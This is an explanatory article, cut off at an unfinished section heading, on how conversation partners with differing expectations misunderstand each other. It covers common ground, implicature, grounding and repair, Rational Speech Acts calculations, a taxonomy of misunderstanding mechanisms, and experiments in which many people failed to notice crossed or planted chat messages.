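# Misunderstandings between conversation partners with different expectations, and how to test whether language models can resolve them

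## What do conversation partners take for granted about each other?

Each partner in a conversation makes unstated assumptions about what the other knows, what the other means by ordinary words, why the two of them are talking and how much the other will say outright. When these expectations differ, both people can follow every word and still understand the conversation differently. Philosophers, linguists, psychologists and sociologists have studied this problem since the 1960s, and computer scientists now test whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, can deal with it.

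On a Sunday, a woman asks an old friend visiting her town how long he will be there. "Not too long," he says, "just till Monday." She says "Oh, that's too bad" and suggests dinner before he goes. He says he would love to, and she promises to book a table. She believes he leaves the next day, so she books for Sunday evening. He meant Monday of the following week, eight days away, and expects dinner some time during the week.

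The opening lines come from a recorded conversation that the psychologists Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs discuss in *Referring as a collaborative process* (1986). In the recording, the listener asked whether the speaker meant a week from tomorrow, and the speaker said yes. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also imagined a version in which the listener just says that it's too bad and the conversation moves on. The dinner is a further invention, added to give the two something to agree about.

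### Four kinds of expectation

Suppose the visitor has taken a week off work and wrongly thinks the woman has heard about it from a mutual acquaintance. If she had, "Monday" could only mean the later one. Clark (2025) writes in *Common Ground*, an article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that people base their guesses about what a partner knows on two kinds of evidence. The first is membership of a community. Two pediatricians who have just met, for example, can assume that they share the practices of pediatrics. The second is experience the two people have had together, including everything they have already said to each other.

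Conversation partners also differ over what a word covers. On a Sunday, some people use "Monday" for the next day, while others call the next day "tomorrow" and use "Monday" for the Monday after that. Clark uses the term communal lexicon for the words that members of a community expect one another to know, such as "infarction" among doctors or "Noe Valley" among San Franciscans. Someone who has never heard of an infarction will at least notice that the word is new to them, but someone who uses "Monday" slightly differently has no unfamiliar word to alert them.

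Conversation partners also take for granted what the conversation is for. The woman may be asking because she wants to make plans, in which case she needs a date, or out of politeness, in which case "not too long" is enough. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) observed that a conversation's purpose may be fixed at the start or develop as people talk, and that in casual talk it can be very indefinite. The visitor probably took the question for small talk, and by the time dinner came up, the date had passed.

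Finally, people differ in how directly they speak and expect others to speak. Some people who say "Dinner before you go" mean it as a firm invitation, while others are just being polite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives a starker example, in which a driver stopped for speeding mentions being in a hurry and asks whether there is some way to settle the matter on the spot. An officer used to hints will recognise the offer of a bribe, but one who takes the question literally might explain how to pay the fine.

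### Common ground and presupposition

The common ground between conversation partners is what they both know or assume, and take each other to know or assume. Two people can have the same information without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then separately sends Barney the same message. Both men know about her visit, but neither knows that the other does. If she writes to them jointly, each can rely on the other's knowing, and her visit becomes part of their common ground.

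The philosopher Stalnaker (2002) gives a stricter definition in *Common Ground*. A proposition is common ground in a group when everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on without end. Accepting a proposition means treating it as true for some reason, with or without believing it. In Stalnaker's example, a party guest, Alice, points out "the man drinking a martini" to Bob. Bob knows that the glass holds mineral water, but he can see whom she means, so he accepts the description and they carry on talking.

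On this account, a speaker presupposes whatever she believes to be common ground. Each partner therefore relies on their own estimate of what is shared, and these estimates can differ. Stalnaker calls the context defective when they do, and he points out that the partners may not notice, because they may all believe that everyone presupposes the same things. After "just till Monday", the visitor and his friend presuppose different things, and neither notices.

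An endless series of beliefs about beliefs is an awkward description of anyone's mind. Clark calculates that checking just the first four levels would involve 30 separate propositions for two people and more than 11,000 for a group of ten. A definition that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis avoids this series by starting from a piece of evidence, called the basis. Something is common ground if each partner has the basis, if the basis indicates to each that both have it, and if it indicates to each that the thing in question is true. For the visitor and his friend, the basis is the sentence about Monday. Both heard it, and each knows that the other did. But it indicates a different departure date to each of them, so the last condition fails for the date. Their common ground includes the fact that he said "Monday", but not when he is leaving.

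Particular phrases also carry presuppositions, which means they take something for granted instead of asserting it. In another of Stalnaker's examples, Alice tells Bob that she will miss a meeting because she has to fetch her sister from the airport. "My sister" presupposes that she has one. Bob may never have heard of a sister, but he will normally just add her to what he knows, which philosophers call accommodation. He can even reply that the sister could take a bus, which disputes Alice's statement but still accepts that she has a sister. Accommodation saves a good deal of time, but it also lets assumptions pass without anyone examining them. "Before you go" presupposes that the visitor is going, which is true, so he has no reason to object, and he and the speaker each assume a date without saying it.

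### What speakers convey without saying it

People convey much of what they communicate without saying it. Grice introduced the term implicature for something conveyed this way. In one of his examples, a man standing beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant unless the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the passer-by conveys that as well.

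Grice explained such inferences with the cooperative principle, a general assumption that people contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that stage. He spelled this out in four groups of maxims and compared each with an everyday task. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, just as a helper asked for four screws should hand over four, not two or six. Under Quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for, just as a helper asked for sugar for a cake should not hand over salt. Under Relation, they should be relevant, since even a good book is no use to someone mixing the ingredients. Under Manner, they should avoid obscurity and ambiguity and be brief and orderly.

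The maxims can conflict, and listeners also use these conflicts to interpret what they hear. Suppose two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France," which is less information than the question calls for. The listener can make sense of this by supposing that the speaker does not know the town, because naming one would then break the maxim that requires evidence for what one says.

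A speaker can withdraw an implicature of this kind without contradiction, unlike something they said outright. The passer-by could add, for example, that the garage is probably shut on Sundays. This makes implicatures easy to repair or deny.

Grice's list of what a listener needs to work out an implicature includes the conventional meaning of the words, the maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both partners have all of this and know that they do. Implicature therefore depends on common ground, and people with different expectations can apply the same maxim and get different results. The visitor might reason that he would have said "tomorrow" if he were leaving the next day, so "Monday" must mean the later date. His friend might reason that he would have said so if he were staying over a week, and that "not too long" suggests a short visit. Both are relying on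 Quantity, but they disagree about how much he needed to say because they disagree about what she already knew.

### Grounding

Partners can catch such differences as they talk. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe grounding as the way a speaker and listener together establish that the listener has understood what the speaker meant, "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". On their account, a contribution to a conversation has two steps. In the presentation step, the speaker says something for the listener to consider. In the acceptance step, the listener gives evidence of having understood it, and the speaker takes that evidence as good enough. A listener who has a doubt can raise it before accepting, and the acceptance step then runs over several turns. This happened in the recorded version of the exchange about Monday.

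Listeners commonly give evidence of understanding by acknowledging what they have heard with a nod or an "uh huh", by taking a fitting next turn, such as answering a question, or by continuing to pay attention. Clark and Brennan regard a fitting next turn as ordinarily excellent evidence, since it usually shows how the listener understood the previous turn. But "Oh, that's too bad" is weak evidence, because it fits whether the listener thinks the departure is tomorrow or in eight days. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs write that continuing with a next turn signals that the listener believes she has understood, though she may be mistaken or pretending.

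People settle for a rough understanding because checking takes effort. Clark and Brennan argue that partners try to minimize the total work the two of them do on each contribution. They therefore check only as closely as their current purpose seems to require. A rough idea of the length of the visit was enough for small talk but not for booking a table, and nobody went back to check what "Monday" meant.

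### Misunderstanding, non-understanding and repair

The computer scientists Hirst, McRoy and colleagues (1994) were designing programs to take part in dialogue. In *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings*, they traced two problems that listeners have to differences in what partners believe and want. In non-understanding, the listener finds no complete meaning for an utterance, or finds several and cannot choose between them. In misunderstanding, she finds one meaning and believes it is complete and correct, but it is not what the speaker intended. They distinguish both from misconception, which is an error in what a person believed about the world before the conversation.

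Non-understanding can prompt a question by itself. A listener who is unsure which of two Mondays the speaker means knows roughly what she is missing, so she has a reason to ask and knows what to ask, though pride or haste may still keep her quiet. A misunderstanding comes to light only if something further happens, because to a listener who has thought of only the wrong Monday, the conversation seems to be going well.

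Either partner can detect a misunderstanding. Suppose a visitor says he is leaving on Monday, and his friend wrongly thinks he means tomorrow. If he then mentions a trip to the coast on Wednesday, she cannot fit this with what she believes unless she reinterprets "Monday". Hirst and colleagues call this a self-misunderstanding, because the person who made the mistake also detects it. In an other-misunderstanding, the partner detects it. For example, she might send him a message that the table is for eight o'clock tonight, and he realises that her message would make perfect sense if he were leaving tomorrow. He may then correct her, or he may say nothing and turn up at eight to spare them both embarrassment. If neither of them notices the misunderstanding, it can continue.

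Repair is the general name for how partners deal with such trouble. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, the sociologists Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) chose the word over "correction" because people also repair talk that contains no error, for instance when they search for a name. They distinguished the person who starts a repair from the person who completes it. Speakers often do both, as when someone says "this year, I mean this quarter". When the listener starts the repair, the speaker usually has to finish it, which takes further turns. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) found listener-started repair in all twelve languages they sampled.

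Listeners can start a repair in more or less specific ways. The study *Eyebrow movements as signals of communicative problems in human face-to-face interaction* uses a common three-way scheme. An open request such as "Huh?" covers the whole previous turn. A restricted request such as "Who?" picks out one part of it. A restricted offer, such as "You mean John?", proposes a meaning for the speaker to confirm or reject. The listener in the recording made a restricted offer when she suggested a week from tomorrow, and a single word settled the matter. Any of these forms can serve as a clarification question, which asks what the partner meant before the listener acts on it.

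All of them require a listener who suspects trouble. If she suspects none, the speaker may still find out from her reply and correct her in the next turn. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, reports a case from a civil defence headquarters, where a press officer asked the chief engineer which ones were closed and which were open. He began pointing out shelters, and she told him that she meant the roads. Schegloff describes this position as the last one that systematically gives people a chance to catch a divergence. The speaker can use it only if the reply would have been different had the listener understood, as the engineer's would have been. But the visitor was told only that it was too bad, and a friend who had the right Monday in mind would have told him the same.

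## Why do different expectations lead to misunderstanding?

The words "just till Monday" fit two departure dates, so the visitor's friend has to use her own expectations to choose between them. She considers how long such visits usually last and how she thinks this man would put it if he were leaving the next day or the week after. If she is wrong about how he talks, she can reason well and still choose the wrong date. She may also feel sure of it, because her confidence comes from the same mistaken idea of him.

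### The same words from different speakers

In *A model of rational interlocutors*, the linguists Wu and Cai (2026) call this idea of the other person a partner model and divide it into three parts. Identity covers what this sort of person is likely to mean and which words they use for it. Fidelity is how reliably the partner's words match their meaning, and knowledge is how much the listener thinks the partner knows. On this account, a listener weighs how well each possible message fits the words against how likely this partner is to mean it.

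Wu and Cai review experiments in which people understood the same words differently depending on who they thought was speaking. In one, Cai and colleagues played British listeners words such as "bonnet", which usually means an engine cover in Britain and a hat in the United States, and asked them to write down the first word that came to mind. Listeners thought of engine covers more often after hearing a British accent and of hats more often after an American one. The difference remained when the researchers removed the accent from "bonnet" and placed it among other words spoken in one accent or the other, so listeners were relying on who they thought was speaking and not just on how the word sounded.

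People also adjust how much they infer from a speaker's choice of words. A listener who hears "pick up the tall cup" normally finds it sooner if there is a short cup beside it, because they infer that the speaker said "tall" to distinguish between the two. Grodner and Sedivy told some listeners that the speaker had an impairment affecting language and social behaviour, and had the speaker mislabel objects during the session. Those listeners showed no sign of making this inference.

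Such adjustments can themselves cause misunderstandings. In an experiment by Lev-Ari, listeners clicked on pictures of a witch, a man on a magic carpet and Santa, and then heard "click the ferry", which sounds the same as "click the fairy" in the local dialect. The screen showed a ferry and a mermaid, but no fairy. Listeners were more likely to click on the mermaid when the speaker was non-native and had made typical errors earlier. They allowed for the speaker's words being unreliable and relied on the theme of the pictures instead, even though the speaker had correctly named the ferry.

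### A worked example

*Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) describes the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model, which calculates such inferences. The model replaces Grice's maxims with the single assumption that speakers choose their words to be useful to the listener without wasting effort. It has three layers. A literal listener takes words at face value. A speaker chooses words by imagining how the literal listener would interpret them. A pragmatic listener works out what such a speaker probably meant.

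Suppose a speaker's friend is one of two people in a picture. Face A has glasses, and face B has glasses and a hat. The speaker can say only "glasses" or "hat", and the listener knows this. Before she speaks, each face is equally likely to be the friend's. (Goodman and Frank's version has a third face with neither, which either word rules out.) The speaker says "glasses".

The literal listener considers only which faces the word applies to. "Glasses" applies to both, so each face gets a probability of 1/2. "Hat" applies only to B, so B gets a probability of 1.

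The speaker prefers the word that would make the literal listener surer of the right face. Her probability of choosing a word is proportional to exp(α × log p), or p^α, where p is the probability that the literal listener would give to the right face after hearing that word. The rationality parameter, α, sets how strongly she favours the more informative word. With α = 4, if she means B, "glasses" has a weight of (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 and "hat" has a weight of 1⁴ = 1. Dividing each weight by their sum, 17/16, gives probabilities of 1/17 for "glasses" and 16/17 for "hat". If she means A, "hat" would be false, so she always says "glasses".

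The pragmatic listener then uses Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities in light of evidence, to infer which face the speaker meant. He multiplies the starting probability of each face by the probability that she would have said "glasses" for it. Face A gets 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, and face B gets 1/2 × 1/17 = 1/34. A's share of the total is 17/18, or about 0.94, because the speaker would almost certainly have said "hat" if she had meant B.

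Now suppose the speaker ignores the listener and picks a true word at random. She is then a literal speaker, and the listener can rely only on the literal meaning of her words. A pragmatic speaker leaves out only what the listener can infer from context. When the literal speaker means B, she says "glasses" half the time, so B has a weight of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, compared with 1/2 for A. The correct probability for A is therefore (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, or about 0.67. The other rows of the table use the same steps with other values of α.

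| How the speaker chooses her word | Chance of "glasses" when she means B | Probability of A after "glasses" |
|---|---|---|
| Any true word at random | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| Rationality 1 | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| Rationality 2 | 1/5 | 0.83 |
| Rationality 4 | 1/17 | 0.94 |

The strength of the inference also depends on what else the speaker could have said. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) works through a game with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. With the rationality parameter set to 1, a listener who hears "blue" assigns the blue square a probability of only 0.6. The listener favors the square because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", while no available word singles out the blue square.

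A listener who mistakes a literal speaker for a pragmatic one believes that he has a 1 in 18 chance of being wrong when he picks A. His real chance is 1 in 3. A is the better guess in either case, but the mistake affects whether he asks the speaker what she meant. Suppose a wrong pick causes him ten times as much trouble as a question. He should then ask whenever his chance of error is above 1 in 10. At 1 in 3 he should ask, but because he believes the chance is 1 in 18, he picks A without asking and misunderstands her whenever she meant B.

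A listener who misjudges how the speaker chooses her words can also reach a different answer. Suppose the listener already thinks the friend is B with a probability of 0.7, and the literal listener starts from the same odds. If the speaker has a rationality of 4, the probability of A is then about 0.69. If she picks true words at random, B is more likely, at about 0.54.

The opposite mistake usually does less harm. A listener who expects random words from a pragmatic speaker assigns A a probability of 0.67 when he could safely assign it 0.94. He may ask an unnecessary question, but the answer will clear up his doubt.

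Goodman and Frank report an experiment with a simple game of this kind, in which people spread $100 of bets over the objects that a speaker might mean. Their average bets correlated strongly with the model's predictions. Goodman and Frank say RSA captures listeners' "perhaps optimistic" assumptions about speakers, and they acknowledge a large body of evidence that speakers are often egocentric and make mistakes. Listeners who expect too much of a speaker, like the one in the example, are therefore probably common.

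*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that the literal listener has no clear place in Grice's account of how people work out implicatures. On this view, a speaker who plans for such a listener is naive, because she considers only the literal meaning of her words. Goodman and Frank include him because, without a layer that takes words at face value, the speaker and listener would reason about each other forever. But the risk of a mismatch doesn't depend on him. It arises whenever a listener misjudges how likely this speaker was to use these words for each possible meaning.

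### When speakers misjudge listeners

A speaker may also say too little if she expects the listener to work out what she left unsaid, but the listener takes her words at face value. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) simulated such pairs in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, expecting partners who reasoned at matching levels to do best.

In each game, a speaker program identified one of several images of coloured shapes by naming its colour, its shape or both, with a small penalty for each word. An explicit speaker planned for a literal listener. A concise speaker planned for a listener who would also consider what else the speaker could have said, so it could often use just one word. In games with five images, the explicit speaker averaged 1.24 words and the concise speaker 1.09. The listener was a neural network that had learned the words imperfectly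 from examples. The researchers tested a literal version of it and a pragmatic version that also reasoned about the alternatives. The table gives the share of five-image games in which the listener chose correctly.

| | Explicit speaker | Concise speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | 85.5% | 80.5% |
| Pragmatic listener | 85.6% | 81.2% |

With the concise speaker, reasoning about alternatives helped as expected, but only by 0.7 percentage points. An explicit speaker helped more, by 5.0 points for the literal listener and 4.4 points for the pragmatic one. Naszádi and colleagues explain that the network had learned the words imperfectly, so it benefited from receiving both the colour and the shape.

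The researchers also varied which speaker the networks learned the words from. Learning from the explicit speaker raised later accuracy by 1.6 points for both literal and pragmatic learners, and building pragmatic reasoning into training raised it by 4.1 points with either speaker. The simulations therefore only partly support the matching hypothesis. When partners may not share the same word meanings, saying more seems to prevent misunderstanding better than pragmatic inference does.

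These games have a tiny vocabulary, and the speakers always know the right words. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) points out that researchers have so far tested speaker models that plan around a changing listener only on simulated listeners, which never account for the possibility that the speaker has overlooked something. A person who receives a short message has to consider that possibility as well.

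### How people learn what a partner's words mean

In the example with the faces, both partners agreed on what "glasses" means, but the visitor and his friend disagreed on "Monday", and basic RSA cannot represent such a difference. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, extended the model to include it. Each person has guesses about what this particular partner means by words, based on guesses about what people in general mean. A doctor, for instance, can expect nearly everyone to share the meaning of "dog", but should allow for a new patient who does not know "sclerotic aorta".

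People revise both sets of guesses as they talk. Write φ for the partner's word meanings, Θ for the meanings common in the community, and D for what has happened with this partner so far. Then

P(φ, Θ | D) ∝ P(D | φ) × P(φ | Θ) × P(Θ)

The term P(D | φ) measures how well a set of meanings, φ, explains what the partner has said and done, D. P(φ | Θ) pulls the guess towards general usage, Θ, and P(Θ) is the starting belief about what that usage is. With a stranger there is no D yet, so the guess depends entirely on beliefs about general usage. This is a sensible way to start, but people from different communities have learned different general usages, and each will begin by assuming the other shares theirs.

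The model accounts for the long descriptions that people give at first. In one simulation, a speaker has two words that might identify an object. She thinks each has a 55% chance of meaning that object to the listener and a 45% chance of meaning the other one. If she uses one word, she has a 45% chance of misleading him. If she uses both, the chance that both mean the wrong object to him is 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%. About half the time the two words will conflict and leave him unsure which object she means, but that does less harm than a false belief. As she sees him choose correctly, she becomes more confident in the words and drops one.

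An early error can leave the partners with conflicting evidence. Suppose the speaker uses a new word for a circle and the listener picks a square. The speaker now has reason to think that the word means "square" to the listener, while the listener learns that she meant the circle and has reason to think that it means "circle" to her. If each adapts to the other, they may swap interpretations and still disagree. In the simulations, they resolved this within a few more turns because after every turn both learned which object the speaker had meant and which one the listener had chosen. Ordinary conversation often gives no such feedback. Hawkins and colleagues point out that people who cannot compare what one meant with what the other understood can only keep relying on their prior expectations.

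Hawkins and colleagues tested their nested model with 92 people in 23 groups of four. Participants described abstract figures to each other in a chat window, playing with each of the other three members of their group in turn. Descriptions got shorter as two partners kept playing and longer again when a new partner arrived, but they started out shorter with each successive partner. Only the nested model predicted all three results. A simpler model in which people use one set of meanings for everybody does not predict the return to longer descriptions, and one in which people start afresh with each partner does not predict the shorter starting descriptions.

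The comparison also shows that applying expectations from one partner to the next without checking can lead partners to use different words. Simulated agents with a single set of meanings for everybody used the same words as their first partner 99% of the time, but the same words as their second only 85% of the time just after switching. The human participants showed no reliable drop.

In that experiment, nobody recorded how each person saw the figures before they talked. Knutsen and Le Bigot recorded this for 26 pairs of English speakers in *The influence of conceptual (mis)match on collaborative referring in dialogue*. They used tangrams, figures made of simple geometric pieces, where one person might see a hammer and another an axe. Each participant first worked alone and wrote a label for every figure. The pairs then played matching games without seeing each other. One partner described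 the figures in order, and the other arranged a set of cards to match. They repeated this for four rounds, switching roles each time. Partners had started with the same view of only 29% of the figures that the researchers could analyse.

When partners had started with different views, the person describing a figure in the second round was less likely to reuse the name from the first. By the third and fourth rounds, this difference was no longer statistically reliable. Differing views also led partners to use more words in the first round and more hedges, such as "kind of", throughout the game. The analyses controlled for how common each label was among all the participants, so these results do not just reflect some figures being easier to name. Knutsen and Le Bigot found no significant effect on the number of speaking turns, although they write that differing views led to more turns throughout.

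The experiment measured how hard people worked to reach agreement but did not compare how many figures they misplaced, so it supports only a modest conclusion. Partners who see things differently have to work harder to agree on a name, but most of the extra effort comes early if they can talk freely and return to the same objects. Partners who exchange only a single remark about Monday do not get a second round.

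### Different conventions for the same act

Conversation partners can agree on what the words mean and still disagree about what the speaker is doing by saying them. In her 1983 work on communication across cultures, the linguist Jenny Thomas called this pragmatic failure. She defined it as "the inability to understand what is meant by what is said" (quoted in Shleykina, 2021).

Thomas distinguished two types of pragmatic failure. Pragmalinguistic failure comes from different conventions for expressing a speech act. For example, "Have you eaten?" is a routine greeting in Chinese, but English speakers may take it as an intrusive question (Abbaschian, 2026, *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*). Sociopragmatic failure comes from different judgements about what is appropriate. For example, two people may both recognise a question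 about salary as a sincere question, but one considers it friendly and the other rude.

Neither type requires anyone to speak the language badly, and fluency may make matters worse, because listeners make allowances for people who seem to be struggling. In a study that Wu and Cai review, Fairchild and Papafragou asked people to rate how much sense it made to write "some people have noses with two nostrils", where "all" would have been more informative. Raters were more lenient when they believed that the writer was not a native speaker. When they read biographies of two writers who had both moved from China, raters were lenient only towards the one described as having a strong accent. Listeners may not make the same allowance for a fluent speaker with different conventions, and may then take an odd choice of words as deliberate.

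Differences over directness can follow the same course. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson proposed in 1987 that people soften a request or criticism according to how much it threatens someone's face, meaning their public self-image. They expressed the weight of the threat as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition their culture considers the act. Brown and Levinson offered the sum as an approximation.

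Suppose a new employee needs her manager to check a document today. On an invented scale from 1 to 5, she rates the social distance between them at 3, his power over her at 4 and the imposition at 3, a total of 10. She writes, "I was wondering whether you might have a chance to look at this at some point." Her manager thinks of the team as informal and rates the same three factors at 1, 1 and 2, a total of 4. With a total that low, he would expect a plain "please check this today" for anything urgent, so he assumes the document can wait and leaves it until next week. Her wording and his interpretation are both sensible given their own totals.

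A hearer who notices very careful wording also cannot tell from the sum whether the speaker feels distant, feels subordinate or thinks she is asking a lot. If a close friend suddenly becomes formal, the hearer may suspect coldness when the friend is only embarrassed by the size of the favour.

### Eleven mechanisms

Abbaschian gathered explanations of misunderstanding from nine fields, including engineering, linguistics and social psychology, and reduced them to eleven mechanisms. Abbaschian counts a difference between what the speaker meant and what the listener understood as a misunderstanding only if it is enough to change what the listener does, commits to or concludes. Eight of the mechanisms mainly create such a difference, two mainly amplify an existing one, and one determines whether anybody detects and repairs it. The table lists them in the order they come into play, with examples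 mostly from Abbaschian's cases.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example | Main role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent underspecification | The speaker has not settled what she means | A manager asks a colleague to look into an account and later cannot say what she wanted | Creates |
| Common-ground overestimation | Someone treats information as shared when it is not | A doctor handing over a patient mentions "some abdominal discomfort" but not the suspected bleeding | Creates |
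| Perspective-taking failure | Someone knows the partner's point of view but does not use it | A listener told to move "the tape" reaches for a roll that the speaker cannot see | Creates |
| Encoding ambiguity | The wording allows two readings and the listener takes the wrong one | A pilot reports being "at takeoff" | Creates |
| Channel and medium distortion | The medium removes or alters information | A text message gives no tone of voice | Amplifies |
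| Referential misalignment | The partners connect an expression to different things | A mother says "switch that off" about the television, and her daughter thinks she means the oven alarm | Creates |
| Presupposition mismatch | The speaker takes for granted something the listener does not accept | "Why did you stop sending the weekly report?" goes to someone who never stopped | Creates |
| Pragmatic inference failure | The listener draws the wrong implicature or none | "I've got a class at noon" does not come across as declining an invitation | Creates |
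| Illocutionary force mismatch | The listener mistakes one act for another | "That would be very difficult" is a refusal, but a colleague hears a request for help | Creates |
| Attributional distortion | Someone blames character or motive for an ordinary difficulty | A hurried reply seems dismissive | Amplifies |
| Repair failure | Nobody checks, or checking does not settle the matter | Two clinicians finish a handover without confirming what they understood | Governs detection |

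The list helps order the causes. The listener who expected too much of the word "glasses" and the manager who saw no urgency in a polite request both failed at pragmatic inference. Partners who see different things in a tangram risk referential misalignment. But the boundaries between the causes are hard to draw. "Monday" could be an encoding ambiguity, because the word allows two readings, or a referential misalignment, because the partners connected it to different days. If the visitor assumed that his friend had heard about his week off, it could also be common-ground overestimation. Abbaschian's rule is to choose the mechanism whose removal would most directly have prevented the misunderstanding, but here removing any of the three might have prevented it.

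Abbaschian calls the taxonomy "conceptual rather than validated". Abbaschian coded all nine example cases alone, and other researchers have not yet tested whether they would classify cases the same way. Only three of the nine cases come from documented events. The taxonomy synthesizes earlier work and does not measure how often each mechanism occurs.

Abbaschian's separation of roles still helps explain why some misunderstandings last. Attributional distortion, for example, can turn a difference over wording into a judgement about a person. Someone who has decided a colleague is dismissive may see no reason to ask what a short reply meant. Abbaschian also distinguishes the size of a misunderstanding from the chance of catching it. A large difference may soon produce an obvious inconsistency, while a small one with serious consequences can leave the conversation looking normal.

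The pilot's report in the table comes from Tenerife, where two aircraft collided in fog on 27 March 1977 and 583 people died. The captain meant that his aircraft had begun its takeoff run, but the controller understood that it was waiting at the takeoff position. The controller could not see the aircraft through the fog, and the radio exchange that followed did not reveal how he had understood the report. In five of Abbaschian's nine cases, including this one, nobody notices the misunderstanding during the exchange. Because the cases are meant to illustrate the mechanisms, this proportion cannot be used to estimate how often people miss misunderstandings in ordinary conversation.

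## How often do people notice that they have misunderstood each other?

Recordings of ordinary conversation cannot show how many misunderstandings people miss, because an unnoticed misunderstanding usually leaves no trace in what they say. Researchers therefore create misunderstandings deliberately and watch whether the partners notice. In several experiments since 1994, a third or more of the participants noticed nothing, although Hirst and colleagues had assumed that year that people are "very good at noticing when a conversation has gone awry".

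### Partners with different goals

In an experiment by Russell and Schober (1999), pairs of people talked about abstract shapes, and the partners in each pair had different goals. The researchers told some pairs about the difference, told others that their goals were the same, and told the rest nothing. As Craycraft, Kriegel and colleagues (2016) recount in *Tit-for-Tat*, only one of the 31 pairs who did not know their goals differed found out. Partners in these pairs routinely misinterpreted each other.

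Suppose one person needs to tell two similar shapes apart, while her partner only wants a rough idea of what each shape looks like. "It's a sort of bird" is enough detail for him, but she needs more. If both believe they want the same thing, she will probably conclude that he is careless or bad at describing shapes, and he may think she is fussy.

With only 31 pairs, the true rate of discovery could be as high as about 17%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The researchers had also lied to some participants, who had little reason to doubt what an experimenter told them about the task. But the pairs who heard nothing about their goals, like most people who start a conversation, had to find the difference by talking, and they almost never did.

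### Chats with a stranger's messages in them

Galantucci and Roberts (2014), in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, tested whether people notice a much more blatant kind of miscommunication. They first asked 20 students and professors to imagine someone who starts talking, in the middle of a conversation, as if to somebody else. All 20 expected the other person to notice.

The researchers then created this situation with instant messages. Two pairs of strangers chatted at the same time for 15 minutes, and neither pair knew about the other. The members of each pair saw the same cartoon of five famous people in different colours and had to find the differences. The other pair's cartoon showed five different people against a different background. Four times during the chat, the software connected everyone to a member of the other pair for 30 seconds. Messages from the other pair looked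 exactly like the real partner's and appeared under the same label, "Partner".

Afterwards, participants answered questions about how the conversation had gone. The researchers then told them that half the people in the study had received some messages meant for someone else, and offered $3 for correctly guessing which group they were in. They left out anyone whose guess contradicted all their other answers, such as a person who guessed "crossed" but reported a smooth chat with nothing unusual. Of the remaining 19 people, 8 thought they had talked to the same partner throughout. In a second study, participants discussed which of the famous people they would most and least like to spend a day with, and 5 of 15 did not notice the crossings.

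People who were looking for the crossings could usually spot them. Four judges tried to tell transcripts of crossed chats from normal ones, and they misclassified only 1 of the 20 crossed transcripts from the first study and 4 of the 20 from the second. When Galantucci and Roberts kept only the participants who had seen clear evidence of a crossing, 5 of 15 in the first study and 3 of 11 in the second had still missed it. But the judges knew that some of the chats were crossed, had no time limit and stood to double their pay, while the participants were busy with the cartoon and had no reason to look for a stranger.

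Some of the people who guessed correctly may have noticed nothing, because participants in psychology experiments tend to suspect tricks. In control sessions without any crossings, 6 of 20 people said that they had received someone else's messages. In the crossed chats, 26 of 40 people said so, before any exclusions. If people who noticed nothing guessed "crossed" as often as the controls did, only about half of the 40 noticed (20 people, plus 30% of the other 20, makes 26). Galantucci and Roberts stress that participants did not do significantly better than a coin toss. But comparing them with the controls is fairer, and it suggests that many people did notice the crossings.

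A crossing could also fit the conversation by chance, or fall at a moment when nobody was typing. Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016), in *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication*, solved this problem by replacing one message from each participant with one that the researchers had written. In one study, participants discussed photos of six historical figures, and the planted message described someone who was not in the photos, such as Oprah, as an icon "of these six". In another, the message named someone who was in the photos but implied the wrong gender for its supposed sender. For example, a man's partner might read that Marilyn was an icon "for women like me", although the two had sat opposite each other a few minutes earlier.

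| What the researchers planted | Participants who missed it |
|---|---|
| Crossed chats, finding colour differences | 8 of 19 (42%) |
| Crossed chats, choosing a companion for a day | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| A famous person who was not in the picture | 15 of 35 (43%) |
| A partner of the wrong gender | 11 of 33 (33%) |

Galantucci and Roberts suggest that the reasoning Grice described may help to hide such misunderstandings, because listeners look for a way to make an odd remark relevant. If a partner suddenly mentions someone who is not in the picture, the listener may suppose that the partner is joking, has made a slip or has changed the subject. This charitable interpretation lets a stranded driver understand a remark about a garage, but it also lets people explain away evidence of a misunderstanding.

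Another explanation may be that the participants mainly wanted a pleasant chat and did not care much about accuracy. One man in the 2016 study became suspicious because his partner mentioned watching the film *Inglourious Basterds*, but he had apparently not been struck by the absence of a famous person from the photos. If people attend mainly to the social side of a conversation, they should notice a change in their partner's gender more readily than an error about a picture. Slightly more participants noticed the change of gender, but the difference was not statistically reliable, so these experiments cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

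Little depended on accuracy in these chats, and the partners could not see each other. Roberts and colleagues note that talking face to face might not make detection easier, because people would have no written record to check and might feel more pressure to be agreeable. Ordinary misunderstandings are also harder to spot in one respect, because a friend's remark about leaving on Monday makes sense even when misunderstood, unlike a sudden message about Oprah.

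### When accuracy is the point

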